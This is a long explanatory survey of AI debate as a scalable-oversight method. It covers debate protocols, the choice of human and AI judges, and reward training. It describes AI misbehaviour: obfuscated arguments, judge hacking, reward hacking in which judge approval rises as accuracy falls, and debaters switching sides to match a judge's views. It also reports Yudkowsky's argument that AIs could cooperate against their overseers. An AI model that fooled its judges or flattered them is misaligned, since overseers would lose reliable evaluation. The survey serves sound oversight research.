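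With the large number, an honest debater might still persuade the judge that the two arguments differ. Experts can check the proof that a test for primes works, so it counts in the proof's favour if nobody has found a mistake. The lack of a counterexample in the ranges means little, because nobody can search them for factors. A reader of *Debate update* suggested that the challenger could start a separate debate about whether the proposer's argument is the untrustworthy kind. The reply was that an expert's reasons may be hard to convey. A physicist who has solved hundreds of problems may feel that an approach will get messy without being able to prove it to a layperson. Barnes and Christiano think that experts can be justifiably 90% confident of many more answers than they can prove to a layperson step by step.

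They conclude that a judge can trust a long argument only if random checks would expose a flaw in it. The argument must therefore either be short enough to search or stay correct unless it contains many flaws.

### Writing the whole argument out

Another reader of *Debate update* suggested that both sides write out their full arguments before the debate starts, so that the challenger can quote any sentence that has no support. According to the reply, this works as long as the whole argument is short enough to write down. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) developed a protocol of this kind in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* and proved what it can do. It is "doubly efficient" because it limits the work of both the honest debater and the judge.

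The proposer writes out every step, and each step must be simple enough for a person to check. The challenger reads the whole argument and either accepts it or points to one step, and the judge checks only that step. An honest proposer wins because no step is wrong, and an honest challenger wins because it can find a wrong step by reading. The dishonest side gains nothing from more computing power. If people's judgements are predictable, the number of questions they must answer doesn't grow with the length of the argument.

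This defeats the argument about the large number because the proposer can no longer end its argument with "this range contains no factor". It has to write out a check of every number in the range, and there are far too many numbers to do that.

Many steps depend on judgements about which people disagree. In one of the paper's examples, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn, and wants the AI to leave out studies with clearly flawed methods. The proposer estimates a 75% probability that a person would call a certain study flawed, and leaves it out. The challenger disputes the estimate, so several people assess the study. If the share who call it flawed is close enough to 75%, the proposer wins.

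Small errors in such estimates can add up over a long argument, so the guarantee depends on a number K that limits their combined effect. If no single estimate is off by more than one percentage point, the probability of the final answer is off by less than K points. The number of human answers needed grows with K². Even when K is 1, the proof requires the judge to detect an error of a sixth of a percentage point, using roughly 20 million answers about the disputed step. The proof wasn't designed to keep this number low, but any poll that precise would need hundreds of thousands of answers. In practice, an organiser would have to accept a much larger margin of error and therefore a weaker guarantee.

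The proposer also has to write far more than in a recursive debate. A program, for example, would need documentation that already answered every plausible criticism. The extra writing may be worthwhile for a legal contract, where the full text exists anyway and, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues note, a misplaced comma has cost companies and governments millions. This approach doesn't help when the full argument is too long for even an AI to write out.

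### Asking the challenger for probabilities

In prover-estimator debate, the proposer doesn't have to write everything out, and the challenger doesn't have to find the flaw. The protocol dates from 2025, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected a mistake in its main theorem in July 2026. The proposer is the "prover". The challenger is the "estimator", which only gives probabilities. They proceed as follows:

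1. The proposer answers the question, and the challenger gives a probability for the claim under debate.
2. The proposer says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right. It also splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. The challenger gives probabilities for the sub-claims.
4. The organiser works out what those probabilities imply for the original claim and compares the result with the challenger's earlier figure. If the two differ, the proposer gains points for having named the right direction and loses points for having named the wrong one.
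5. The proposer picks the sub-claim whose probability it thinks is most wrong, and they repeat the process on it. At the end, the judge's own answer takes the place of the challenger's probabilities.

Suppose a dishonest proposer splits a false claim into ten sub-claims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The challenger says that each is 90% likely to be true. The proposer picks one, says that 90% is too low, and the judge decides. The proposer gains 0.1 if the sub-claim is true, which happens nine times out of ten, and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average it gains nothing, because it doesn't know which sub-claim is false.

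Now suppose the proposer is honest and all ten sub-claims are true, but the argument needs every one of them. A dishonest challenger can say the main claim is certainly false and each sub-claim is 90% likely. Those figures are consistent because they describe a case where exactly one sub-claim is false. The challenger is completely wrong about the main claim, but the proposer gains only 0.1 by pointing out that 90% is too low for a sub-claim. A second round could reduce the error in the challenger's figures to 0.01.

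The protocol therefore works for honest proposers only if their arguments are stable. An argument is stable with parameter ρ if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the sub-claims cause an error of at most ρ × ε in the probability of the main claim. If the main claim depends on all ten sub-claims being true, ρ is 10. The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ each round, so the honest proposer recovers its earlier losses when the challenger's figures conflict with each other or with the judge.

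Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that in a debate with d rounds, an honest proposer that has a stable argument and can answer all of its own sub-claims earns at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ on average, whatever the challenger does. They also prove that against any given proposer, some challenger can limit the proposer's average to about that amount multiplied by the share of questions it gets right, so the proposer does best by being right. The second result doesn't depend on stability, which means an unstable argument gives a dishonest proposer no advantage. However, an honest proposer with only an unstable argument may lose, so the protocol prevents wrong acceptances but rejects some correct answers.

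The guarantee holds only on average over many questions, not for each one, and it requires a challenger that has adapted to the particular proposer it faces. The amount of computation the challenger needs includes a factor of 2³ᑫ, where q is the number of sub-claims in each split. With ten sub-claims, that factor is about a billion. The proof shows that a good enough challenger exists, but its procedure for constructing one needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it.

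### Objecting that an argument hangs on too few points

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposes a simpler protocol. The challenger still doesn't have to know which sub-claim is false, but it can object that the proposer's argument depends too heavily on a few sub-claims. If the objection is right, the proposer loses.

One example is a claim that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the published papers on the subject support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and the proposer lists those it claims are sound and support the assumption. In fact, most of the papers don't meet both conditions, so at most 49 do.

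If the proposer lists 66 papers, at least 17 of them don't belong there. If the challenger picks one of the 66 at random for the judge to read, the chance that it was wrongly counted is at least 17 in 66, or slightly more than a quarter. Even if the chance were exactly a quarter, ten independent checks would find at least one such paper about 94% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁰).

If the proposer lists only 50 papers, a single wrong one makes the claim false. Checking one paper at random may have only a 2% chance of finding it, so the judge may need to read all 50 to be sure. Under the new rule, the challenger can instead object that the result depends on every paper.

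An honest proposer will sometimes lose this way, because on some subjects exactly 50 of 99 papers will support the claim. Li and colleagues reply that people should be very suspicious of an argument that relies on fuzzy human judgement at each step and fails if a single judgement is wrong. That seems right for this example, since anyone who assesses 50 papers is likely to be wrong about at least one.

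The protocol needs a measure of how few points an argument depends on, and Li and colleagues use fractional block sensitivity (ρ), which is the same quantity as the stability parameter in prover-estimator debate. Each sub-claim gets a weight, chosen so that any set of errors that would overturn the claim has a total weight of at least 1. ρ is the smallest total weight across all sub-claims that meets this condition. With 66 papers, it takes 17 errors to overturn the majority, so each paper gets a weight of 1/17 and ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. With 50 papers, one error is enough, so each gets a weight of 1 and ρ is 50. If the challenger picks sub-claims with probabilities proportional to their weights, it picks a false one at least 1/ρ of the time.

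| Papers the proposer lists, out of 99 | Fewest that must be wrong if the claim is false | Lowest chance that one check finds a wrong one | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 50 | 51% | 2.0 |
| 66 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 55 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

Whether a paper is sound may itself be too hard a question for the judge, in which case the debaters have to split it further. The full protocol works as follows:

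1. The proposer splits the claim into sub-claims and says which are true. Its answers have to imply the claim.
2. The challenger calculates ρ. If it is above a limit set in advance, the proposer loses.
3. Otherwise the challenger picks a sub-claim at random, using the weights, and the debaters repeat the process on it.
4. After d rounds of splitting, the judge decides the sub-claim they have reached. If the proposer was wrong about it, the proposer loses.

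If a claim is false, the challenger has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false sub-claim in each round, so over d rounds, one run of the debate has at least a ρ⁻ᵈ chance of catching a false answer. Suppose each claim splits into 99 sub-claims, ρ is at most 4, and d is 3. The full argument then has 99³ = 970,299 final claims, but one run has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a false answer. About 190 runs, each with a single question for the judge, catch it 95% of the time. More generally, Li and colleagues show that a number of runs proportional to ρᵈ log n, where n is the length of the question, makes a miss very unlikely.

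If the argument needed all 99 sub-claims at every level, as a mathematical proof needs all its steps, ρ would be 99. The chance of catching a false answer in one run could be as low as 1 in 970,299, and random checks would be no better than reading everything.

The protocol also has stronger guarantees than prover-estimator debate. They hold for every question instead of on average, and each side does best by being honest whatever the other does. The challenger doesn't need a strategy tailored to its opponent. It has to understand how the argument fits together, but it doesn't need to know whether the sub-claims are true.

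Li and colleagues also prove that no other protocol can do much better on the same kind of argument. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, being right with probability 1 − ε takes at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ checks. For 95% reliability with ρ = 4 and d = 3, that is 58 checks, compared with the 190 runs above. The count includes checks the challenger makes on its own by predicting what the judge would say. The proof assumes that the only way to learn how people would judge something is to ask them. Protocols for ordinary computer programs can avoid such limits by using the program's code, but no such code is available for human judgement.

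An argument may not need a challenger if its final answer would stay the same even if a small fraction ε of the individual judgements were wrong. For such arguments, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, replace the challenger with random spot checks. They object that debate requires two equally able AI systems, one of which is truthful. With their method, the judge needs a number of checks roughly proportional to 1/ε. In the simplest version, the proposer has to commit to all its answers before it learns which ones the judge will check. The drawback is that someone has to specify the whole procedure in advance, whereas the debaters in a recursive debate can decide how to split a claim when they get to it.

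A challenger is still worth having if it can do better than chance. It should choose a paper it suspects, and pick at random only when it knows that something is wrong but not where.

### What the theorems leave out

All of these protocols assume that people judge the final point correctly, apart from random disagreement in the caffeine example. In the protocol of Li and colleagues, a single failed check defeats the proposer, so an honest proposer loses whenever the judge makes a mistake. If the judge is wrong 1% of the time, an honest proposer has only a 15% chance of surviving 190 runs. If three people decide each final point by majority and their mistakes are independent, the chance rises to about 94%. Voting doesn't correct errors that most people share, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues left as an open problem.

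The debaters also need a valid way to split the claim. Li and colleagues assume that everyone has agreed on a rule for combining the sub-claims, such as taking the majority, and that the judge can tell when a split is valid. If there are 150 relevant papers and the proposer presents only the 99 that suit it, each of the 66 it counts in its favour may still pass a check, so the challenger needs a chance to dispute the list before sampling from it.

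Some claims don't have a stable split. Chen and colleagues introduce their spot checks with the example of a legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. But such a contract isn't robust, because one bad clause can ruin it, and spot checks would probably miss that clause. Writing the argument out in full suits this case better. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that future protocols could require debaters to prove mathematical sub-claims in a form that a computer can check, and to use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

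Finally, the theorems apply to debaters who play well, and training may not produce such debaters. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained two copies of a small language model (about a billion parameters) as the proposer and challenger in a prover-estimator debate. The questions came from QuALITY, the collection used in the early debate experiments, and larger models decided the final points. The debaters settled into strategies that exploited the challenger's weaknesses or conveyed no useful information, and they didn't become more truthful.

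Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between what the rules reward and what models can learn from this kind of training, and they argue that model size isn't the only cause. The experiment is too small to establish that. Before training, the challenger sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, and Guan and Hou trained it to match the larger models' verdicts instead of giving it the reward in the theory. Still, the experiment shows that models won't necessarily learn to play the right game when it is set up for them. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, from the UK AI Security Institute, lists what debate would need before a developer could rely on it for training. Besides good human input and a solution to obfuscated arguments, the list includes "exploration guarantees", or assurance that the models have tried enough different strategies during training.

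An organiser who isn't training anything can still test the narrowing. Someone plants one error in each of a few dozen long arguments, and the organiser counts how often the challenger's choices lead the judge to it, compared with choices made at random. A good result shows that the challenger can narrow a long argument to an ordinary mistake, but not that it can find one a proposer has tried to hide in an obfuscated argument, which may be harder.

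## How to choose the judge and allow for what the judge already believes

Every way of narrowing a dispute leaves one last point for the judge, and the theorems assume that she decides it correctly. In practice, some of the beliefs she brings are wrong. An organiser can use people or AI models as judges, and one judge or several, so it helps to know how each responds to an argument against what they already believe.

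### People who start with the wrong idea

Carro and colleagues studied this with 507 people and several AI models. They chose ten scientific and technical subjects that few people know well, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each, with one true and one false statement per pair. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the country paid for exploratory research and decided such flights weren't viable. The false statement fits a broader false belief, that nobody has ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft, and the debater defending the statement had to argue in line with that belief.

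Participants first gave their view of the broad subject, then chose between the two statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. They then either read three rounds of debate between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and chose again.

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right beforehand | 41.3% | 51.3% |
| Right afterwards | 57.6% | 48.8% |
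| Switched from wrong to right | 19 people | 16 people |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 people | 18 people |
| Average confidence, before and after | 58, 68 | 57, 73 |

The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but the final score is modest. If 92 people guessed between the two statements, they would do at least this well about 9% of the time. The group's accuracy could start below 50% because the false statements were meant to sound plausible and about half the participants held the wrong broad belief.

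The debate group also started ten points lower than the consultancy group, so it had more room to improve, and with groups this small, a nine-point difference between the final scores could easily be chance. The changes in people's answers are better evidence. After a debate, nearly five people corrected a mistake for each one who gave up a right answer. After a consultancy, slightly more people got worse than got better, and their confidence rose more.

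People who held the wrong broad belief improved the most, from 20% correct to 44%, though most of them still chose the false statement. Those who held the right broad belief went from 62% to 70%. Neither change was significant by itself.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a different question on the same subject. For example, someone who had read about the American ban might be asked whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4% of the time, compared with 50.6% on the question they answered before the debate, and the later score wasn't significantly better than guessing. Carro and colleagues take the 58.4% as a sign that the benefit carries over to related questions, because it is close to the 57.6% above. But the uncertainty in that comparison is about 14 points in either direction, so the benefit might carry over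 fully or hardly at all.

### People with strong views

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) tested debate on COVID-19, a subject many people care deeply about. The study recruited 34 people with mainstream views on COVID-19 and 34 sceptics, and had them judge factual claims that experts had checked against scientific papers. A judge whose general view is sound can still get a specific claim wrong. For example, someone who correctly believes that masks work may resist the true claim that homemade cloth masks work less well than surgical ones.

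The debaters and consultants were copies of GPT-4o, now an old model, and had access to relevant sources. Judges could question them during the three rounds.

| Judges | Right before and after debate | Right before and after consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2%, 71.1% | 63.4%, 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0%, 69.0% | 59.3%, 64.3% |
| All | 63.2%, 70.1% | 61.4%, 60.0% |

Debate led consultancy by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and by 4.7 points among sceptics, though the lead among sceptics was not statistically significant. These figures are the basis for the claim in the paper's abstract that mainstream judges benefited most, but debate itself raised both groups by about seven points.

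The leads differ because the consultant misled mainstream judges more often than sceptics. When it argued for a wrong answer to judges who had started with the right one, 39.5% of mainstream judges kept their answer, compared with 60.9% of sceptics. Sceptics may trust an AI adviser less.

Confident mistakes were harder to correct. Judges who were at least 70% confident in a wrong answer changed to the right one after a third of the debates, compared with 62% of debates for judges who were less than 40% confident.

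Debate also gave judges a better idea of when they were right. Rahman and colleagues averaged the squared gap between a judge's confidence and the result, counting a right verdict as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies, in which they heard only one adviser. Reporting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, which is better than the judges did after consultancies.

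### AI models as judges

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to AI judges, and the results varied from model to model.

| Judge | Right before the debate | Right after the debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma, a very small model, were statistically significant, though the fall for Claude Sonnet 4 came close. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after hearing a consultant, dropping from 84.4% to 76.6%.

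The most likely explanation is that these models' training data already contained most of the facts, so the debaters could tell them little that was new. Debate helped AI judges much more in the experiment by Khan and colleagues, who hid the story from the judges. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives the judge missing information, and less when it has to change what the judge already believes.

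An AI model can be a better judge than a person even if debate helps it less. Debates lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy to 79% and raised people's to 58%. An organiser should choose a judge by its final error rate on the kind of question she has, and by which error it tends to make. AI judges tend to accept too many answers. In 14 of the 20 combinations of models, task and format that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, wrong acceptances made up at least 70% of the judge's errors.

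AI judges can also be too easily persuaded, as Gemma was. Legal Futures' *Groundbreaking test finds AI judges "too persuadable"* reports the same complaint about AI judges in legal cases.

Carro and colleagues instructed some AI judges to hold the wrong broad belief, to imitate human prejudice. Claude Sonnet 4 then started at 13.1% and fell to 8.1% after the debates, while Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These figures are hard to interpret because the instructions told the model both to answer from the assigned point of view and to change its mind if the reasons were strong enough. A judge that kept its original answer may just have been following the first instruction.

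Rahman and colleagues had more success with a similar method. Their AI judges with human-like profiles were right 78.5% of the time after a debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for AI judges without profiles. Since the two experiments had different results, an organiser who wants to know how a certain group will judge should ask some of its members.

### Debaters that know the judge's views

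A debater who knows what the judge believes can argue for that instead of for the truth. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, tested whether AI models would do this. They asked four models for their views on 300 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion, and kept the 145 that every model answered consistently when reworded. Then they described to each model a judge who would probably disagree with its view, and let the model choose which side to defend.

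When the models had a description of the judge, they often switched to the side the judge was likely to favour, but they rarely switched without one. An organiser who lets the proposer choose its answer should therefore keep the judge's opinions out of the proposer's instructions.

In the same experiment, debaters were more persuasive when they defended what they believed. That is encouraging if their beliefs are true, but if two copies of a model share a false belief, the copy assigned to the false answer may argue better than the copy assigned to the true one. However, when a second AI compared single arguments outside the debates, it rated those that went against the writer's beliefs as clearer and more relevant. A judge who scores the quality of the writing could therefore favour the debater who doesn't believe its case.

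When the debaters took turns, the judge significantly favoured the second speaker in five of the six pairings of models.

Claude 3.5 Haiku judged every debate. The questions had no right answers, so the results don't measure accuracy. The judge also relied mostly on its own views, choosing the same side of a given question about 85% of the time, whichever models were debating.

### Mistakes that judges share

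Voting can correct individual judges' random errors, but not errors that most of the judges share. Winning a debate by exploiting a judge's systematic errors is called judge hacking. Carro and colleagues report that Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), in *Judge hacking in recursive debate protocols*, argue that shared errors could let a dishonest debater win and that a varied jury may reduce this risk.

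Suppose a proposer claims that a patient probably has a rare disease because her test was positive. The disease affects 1 in 10,000 people, and the test gives the right result 99% of the time. Out of 10,000 people, about 100 healthy ones will test positive along with the one who is ill. The patient's chance of being ill is therefore about 1%, although 99% seems obvious to many people.

In a debate that splits claims into smaller ones, the proposer can concede every other point and steer the dispute to whether a positive result from such an accurate test means that the patient is probably ill. The challenger correctly argues that it doesn't, and may even give the calculation, but the judge may still trust her intuition. A long argument has many points on which the debate could end, and the proposer needs only one that judges get wrong. A judge who is right about 99% of randomly chosen points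 could be wrong about most of the points that a skilled proposer picks.

Adding judges who share the same intuition makes this worse. The table gives the chance that a majority is right when the judges make mistakes independently.

| Each judge is right | Majority of 3 | Majority of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 70% of the time | 78% | 87% |
| 40% of the time | 35% | 29% |

Voting amplifies whatever the typical judge tends to think. Judges who are right 70% of the time overall may be right less than half the time on questions that trigger a common mistake, and a larger jury will get those questions wrong more reliably.

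A varied jury helps if fewer than half its members make the mistake. Suppose judges who share the false intuition are right about the test 20% of the time, and judges who don't are right 90% of the time. With three judges who share it, the majority is right only 10% of the time. Replacing one of them with a statistician raises this to 33%, and replacing two raises it to 85%. One statistician on a jury of three is therefore not enough unless she persuades another judge or her vote counts for more.

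### Voting and discussion in practice

To test voting by people, Carro and colleagues sorted participants who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three. The majority was right in 43.1% of the groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Weighting each vote by the judge's confidence gave 45.8% before and 65.3% after, the best result for people in any condition.

Most of this improvement came from the debate. In much the same set of experiments, single judges who read a debate were correct about 61% of the time, so voting added only a few percentage points. Weighted voting was correct for two more of the 72 groups than simple voting.

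Talking in small groups for three to ten minutes after the debate did not make people more accurate. Before they talked, 63.0% of them were right, compared with 62.2% at the end.

Carro and colleagues told some judges on each AI panel to hold the right broad belief and the rest to hold the wrong one, so that one side had a majority of one. Voting didn't produce a significant gain, and seven judges did no better than three. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to agree on a verdict, their accuracy fell from 49.0% to 44.0% during the discussion. Most of the drop came from panels where the majority had started with the right belief, whose accuracy fell from 92.6% to 81.9%.

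Judges in the minority sometimes gave in to the majority, and they did so more often when they were right. In panels of three copies of the same model, a lone judge with the right belief abandoned it 25.8% of the time, while one with the wrong belief adopted the right answer 17.7% of the time. This happened even though the judges who were right had started out slightly more confident.

Mixed panels did better. With seven judges drawn from different models and given different personal profiles, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Judges with the wrong belief now changed their minds more than twice as often as those with the right one. Carro and colleagues changed the models and the profiles at once, so the improvement could come from either. They also didn't test simple voting on mixed panels, which would have taken less compute than discussion.

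### Spotting a flaw or distrusting everyone

Courts have long relied on opposing experts to expose bad evidence. Levett and Kovera (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Opposing Expert Witnesses for Educating Jurors about Unreliable Expert Evidence*, tested whether this works. Mock jurors read a trial transcript in which the defence called an expert. The versions differed in whether the expert's research was sound or flawed, and in whether the prosecution called its own expert to reply.

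The second expert's reply made jurors more sceptical of expert testimony in general, but it didn't help them tell sound research from flawed research, even when it covered the first expert's methods.

A challenger could also make a debate judge more skeptical of every answer, right or wrong. Suppose she accepts 80% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones without a challenger, but 60% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones with one. She catches more wrong answers with the challenger, but only because she has become harder to convince of anything. Experiments in which the judge must choose between two answers can't reveal this, because a judge who distrusts both sides still has to pick one. A trial run of the proposer-challenger format will reveal it if enough of the answers are right.

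A false claim can also influence people after someone has corrected it. *Is justice blind or myopic?* (Pantazi, Klein and Kissine, 2020), a study of mock jurors and professional judges, cites earlier experiments in which people tended to believe information even when it was clearly marked as false. If the software finds that a quotation isn't genuine, deleting it is safer than showing it to the judge with a warning.

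### Yudkowsky and Irving on relying on the judge

In August 2026, Irving debated scalable oversight with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who has warned for decades about the dangers of advanced AI. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), Yudkowsky's opening position was that today's institutions, or anything close to them, probably can't align AI systems much smarter than people. Irving signalled that he strongly disagreed.

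Yudkowsky argued against relying on human judges in an earlier essay, *AGI Ruin* (2022). People who rate an AI system's work make regular, predictable errors, so a system that learns exactly what they reward learns to produce those errors too. A more capable system makes this worse because it is better at finding cases where the judge's approval doesn't match the truth. He also argued that setting AI systems against each other stops working once they can reason about each other well enough to cooperate.

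Some AI systems already have the persuasive skill this argument requires. Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* (2026) reports on AI systems that were better than human experts at changing people's minds. In a debate, though, both sides have that skill, and Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

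Irving's best case is a limited one. The safety case he wrote with colleagues at UK AISI lists good human input as a condition developers have to meet, and doesn't assume that people judge well or that debate will provide that input. It covers a system that isn't extremely superhuman and that a company uses internally for alignment research. A few mistakes are acceptable in that setting, and training continues while the system is in use, so the judge can sometimes be wrong as long as her errors are rare and none is disastrous.

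The disagreement about judges depends on whether their remaining errors stay rare when a debater is looking for them. Existing experiments provide little evidence about this. The debaters in the 2026 experiment defended statements the researchers had assigned, and could not look for the claims that most easily fool people. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their results describe average cases, not the worst ones. Irving has said that past experiments on scalable oversight were also too weak to detect obfuscated arguments, and that he hopes for more experiments with human participants.

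Yudkowsky's objection is strongest when a debater gets thousands of attempts against the same judge, as in training. Irving's conditions are easier to meet when someone is checking a single answer and can tolerate an occasional mistake.

### Setting up the judging

If the two sides defend different answers, they can write at the same time, and the organiser can show their arguments in one order to some judges and in the reverse order to others. If the challenger has to see the proposer's answer first, as it should when the likely fault is an omission, one side will have the last word. The organiser can test the proposer's rebuttal on answers that someone has already checked, recording the judge's verdict after the objection and again after the rebuttal. If the rebuttal persuades the judge to accept as many wrong answers as right ones after first rejecting them, it isn't worth including.

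A weak judge may need the rebuttal more than a strong one. In training runs on mathematics, Kenton and colleagues found that a deliberately weakened judge with access to the proposer's rebuttal was nearly as accurate as the standard judge without it.

The judge should write down her answer and her confidence before she reads anything, and the debaters shouldn't see either. The organiser can then report results separately for judges who started with the right answer and those who started with the wrong one. Suppose 20 judges start right and 20 start wrong, and after a debate 18 of the first group (90%) and 9 of the second (45%) are right. Accuracy has risen from 50% to about 68%. If 80% of the people who will use the debate start out wrong, the same rates give an accuracy of only 54%.

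An organiser can use the judge's confidence after the debate to help decide which verdicts to accept, but has to set the cut-off using their own trial. In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, 94% of judges who were at least 75% confident were right, compared with only 74% in the one by Carro and colleagues. Confidence after a consultancy is a poor guide because it rises whether or not the judge becomes more accurate.

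If one judge makes too many errors, three who differ in background or underlying model are a better next step than seven who are alike. Each should vote before hearing from the others, so that a correct minority vote is recorded. If they then discuss the case, they shouldn't be required to reach agreement. To find the mistakes they share, the organiser can include wrong answers known to exploit common false intuitions, like the one about the rare disease. *Can we trust the judge?* proposes using cognitive science methods in debate experiments for a similar purpose.

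A panel doesn't have to decide by simple majority. *When Consensus Acquits* describes the rule for criminal trials in the Mishnah, an early collection of Jewish law, under which a majority of one is enough to acquit but a conviction needs a majority of two. Suppose that each of three judges accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of right ones, and that their mistakes are independent:

| Votes needed to accept an answer | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected |
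|---|---|---|
| Two of three | 22% | 3% |
| All three | 3% | 27% |

Requiring all three votes makes sense when acting on a wrong answer would be much worse than rejecting a right one. If the judges make some of the same mistakes, they will accept more wrong answers than the table shows.

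## How to reward both sides for winning without teaching them to fool the judge

When developers use a judge's verdicts as rewards, the debaters can learn the judge's blind spots along with the subject.

### How a verdict becomes a reward

Developers usually use reinforcement learning to train models on a judge's verdicts. The model answers a question several times, the judge scores each answer, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to write answers like the ones that scored above average. Suppose an AI judge gives four answers to a mathematics problem 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. The average is 0.5, so the model will write more answers like the first two. If the 0.9 answer was wrong but sounded certain, the training has taught the model to sound certain even when it is wrong.

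The judge normally stays the same throughout training, so a trick that fools it once will keep working. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, measured this effect without a challenger by training two small language models on school mathematics problems, using eight AI judges that saw each solution but not the right answer. Accuracy on new problems was lower after training in ten of the 12 combinations of model and judge, and no combination raised it by more than four percentage points. With one judge, the share of the smaller model's answers that the judge accepted rose from 57% to 91%, while the share that were right fell from 33% to 25%. With the worst judge, the model ended up right 2% of the time, and the judge accepted every answer.

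Most of the accepted mistakes were ordinary errors in fluent solutions. In one, the model adds the 5, 8 and 28 pictures drawn by three children and gets 31 instead of 41. When Wang instead rewarded the larger model for matching the true answers, its accuracy rose by about five points, so it could learn from this kind of training if the rewards were correct.

A better judge reduces the damage but doesn't prevent it. Late in training, Wang's best judge accepted about half of the wrong answers, and the other judges accepted between 76% and 99%.

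### Training debaters on assigned answers

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) found that training debaters to win can make the judge more accurate. As in the New York debates, the questions were about stories that the judge couldn't read. A small Llama model first learned from transcripts of earlier debates and then debated copies of itself. The judge was a version of GPT-4-Turbo, and the reward for each speech was the judge's expected confidence in the speaker's side at the end of the debate.

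Their algorithm compares two speeches for the same side. The standard version uses only which speech did better, but Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If the speeches earn r₁ and r₂, the model learns to prefer the first with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−γ(r₁ − r₂)))

where γ is a constant the developer chooses. If γ is 5, rewards of 0.8 and 0.6 give a preference of 73%, and rewards of 0.8 and 0.2 give one of 95%. A speech that does only slightly better therefore changes the model less.

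After this training, the judge was four percentage points more accurate. Training a consultant to persuade the same judge produced no such gain. Much of the benefit of debate came from hearing both cases, since most of its advantage over consultancy disappeared when the judge read two consultants' arguments for opposite answers side by side. But judges in that version didn't become more accurate as the consultants became more persuasive.

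The experimenters assigned each debater its answer, so the training could improve the arguments but not the answers. A developer who plans to use the model without a debate needs training that improves the answers.

### Training the proposer to give better answers

In their 2026 experiment at Google DeepMind, Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer. One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, played both proposer and challenger. The judge was a smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which didn't change during training. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge could solve 67% of the test problems by itself. The debating model's accuracy started slightly below the judge's and soon passed it.

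Each debater's reward was its share of the judge's eight votes, so if six went to the proposer, it received 0.75 and the challenger received 0.25. Kenton and colleagues knew the true answers but used them only to measure the results.

To train one turn of the debate, the algorithm kept the earlier turns fixed, generated several versions of that turn and continued the debate from each one to a verdict. The challenger therefore learned which of several objections to the same solution took the most votes away from the proposer. Both debaters could reason privately before writing. The challenger lost points if the objection it showed the judge went over a word limit.

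Kenton and colleagues also trained the model without a challenger, and again with the true answers in place of the judge:

| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge, without a challenger | 72.6% |
| Judge, with a challenger | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding the challenger closed 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on the true answers. The gain was small, at two percentage points, and it comes from three training runs without a challenger and four with one. Kenton and colleagues estimate a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

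After the peak, accuracy fell as training continued without a challenger, even though the judge's approval kept rising, but it stayed near its peak with a challenger. This stability is the more useful result, because a developer who has no true answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall and so can't know when to stop training. Some of it may come from slower learning, because the debate runs used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the proposer's solutions.

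### Measuring whether the judge still works

Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which combines both kinds of correct verdict and both kinds of error:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of right answers the judge accepts, TN is the number of wrong answers it rejects, FP is the number of wrong answers it accepts, and FN is the number of right answers it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth scores about 0.

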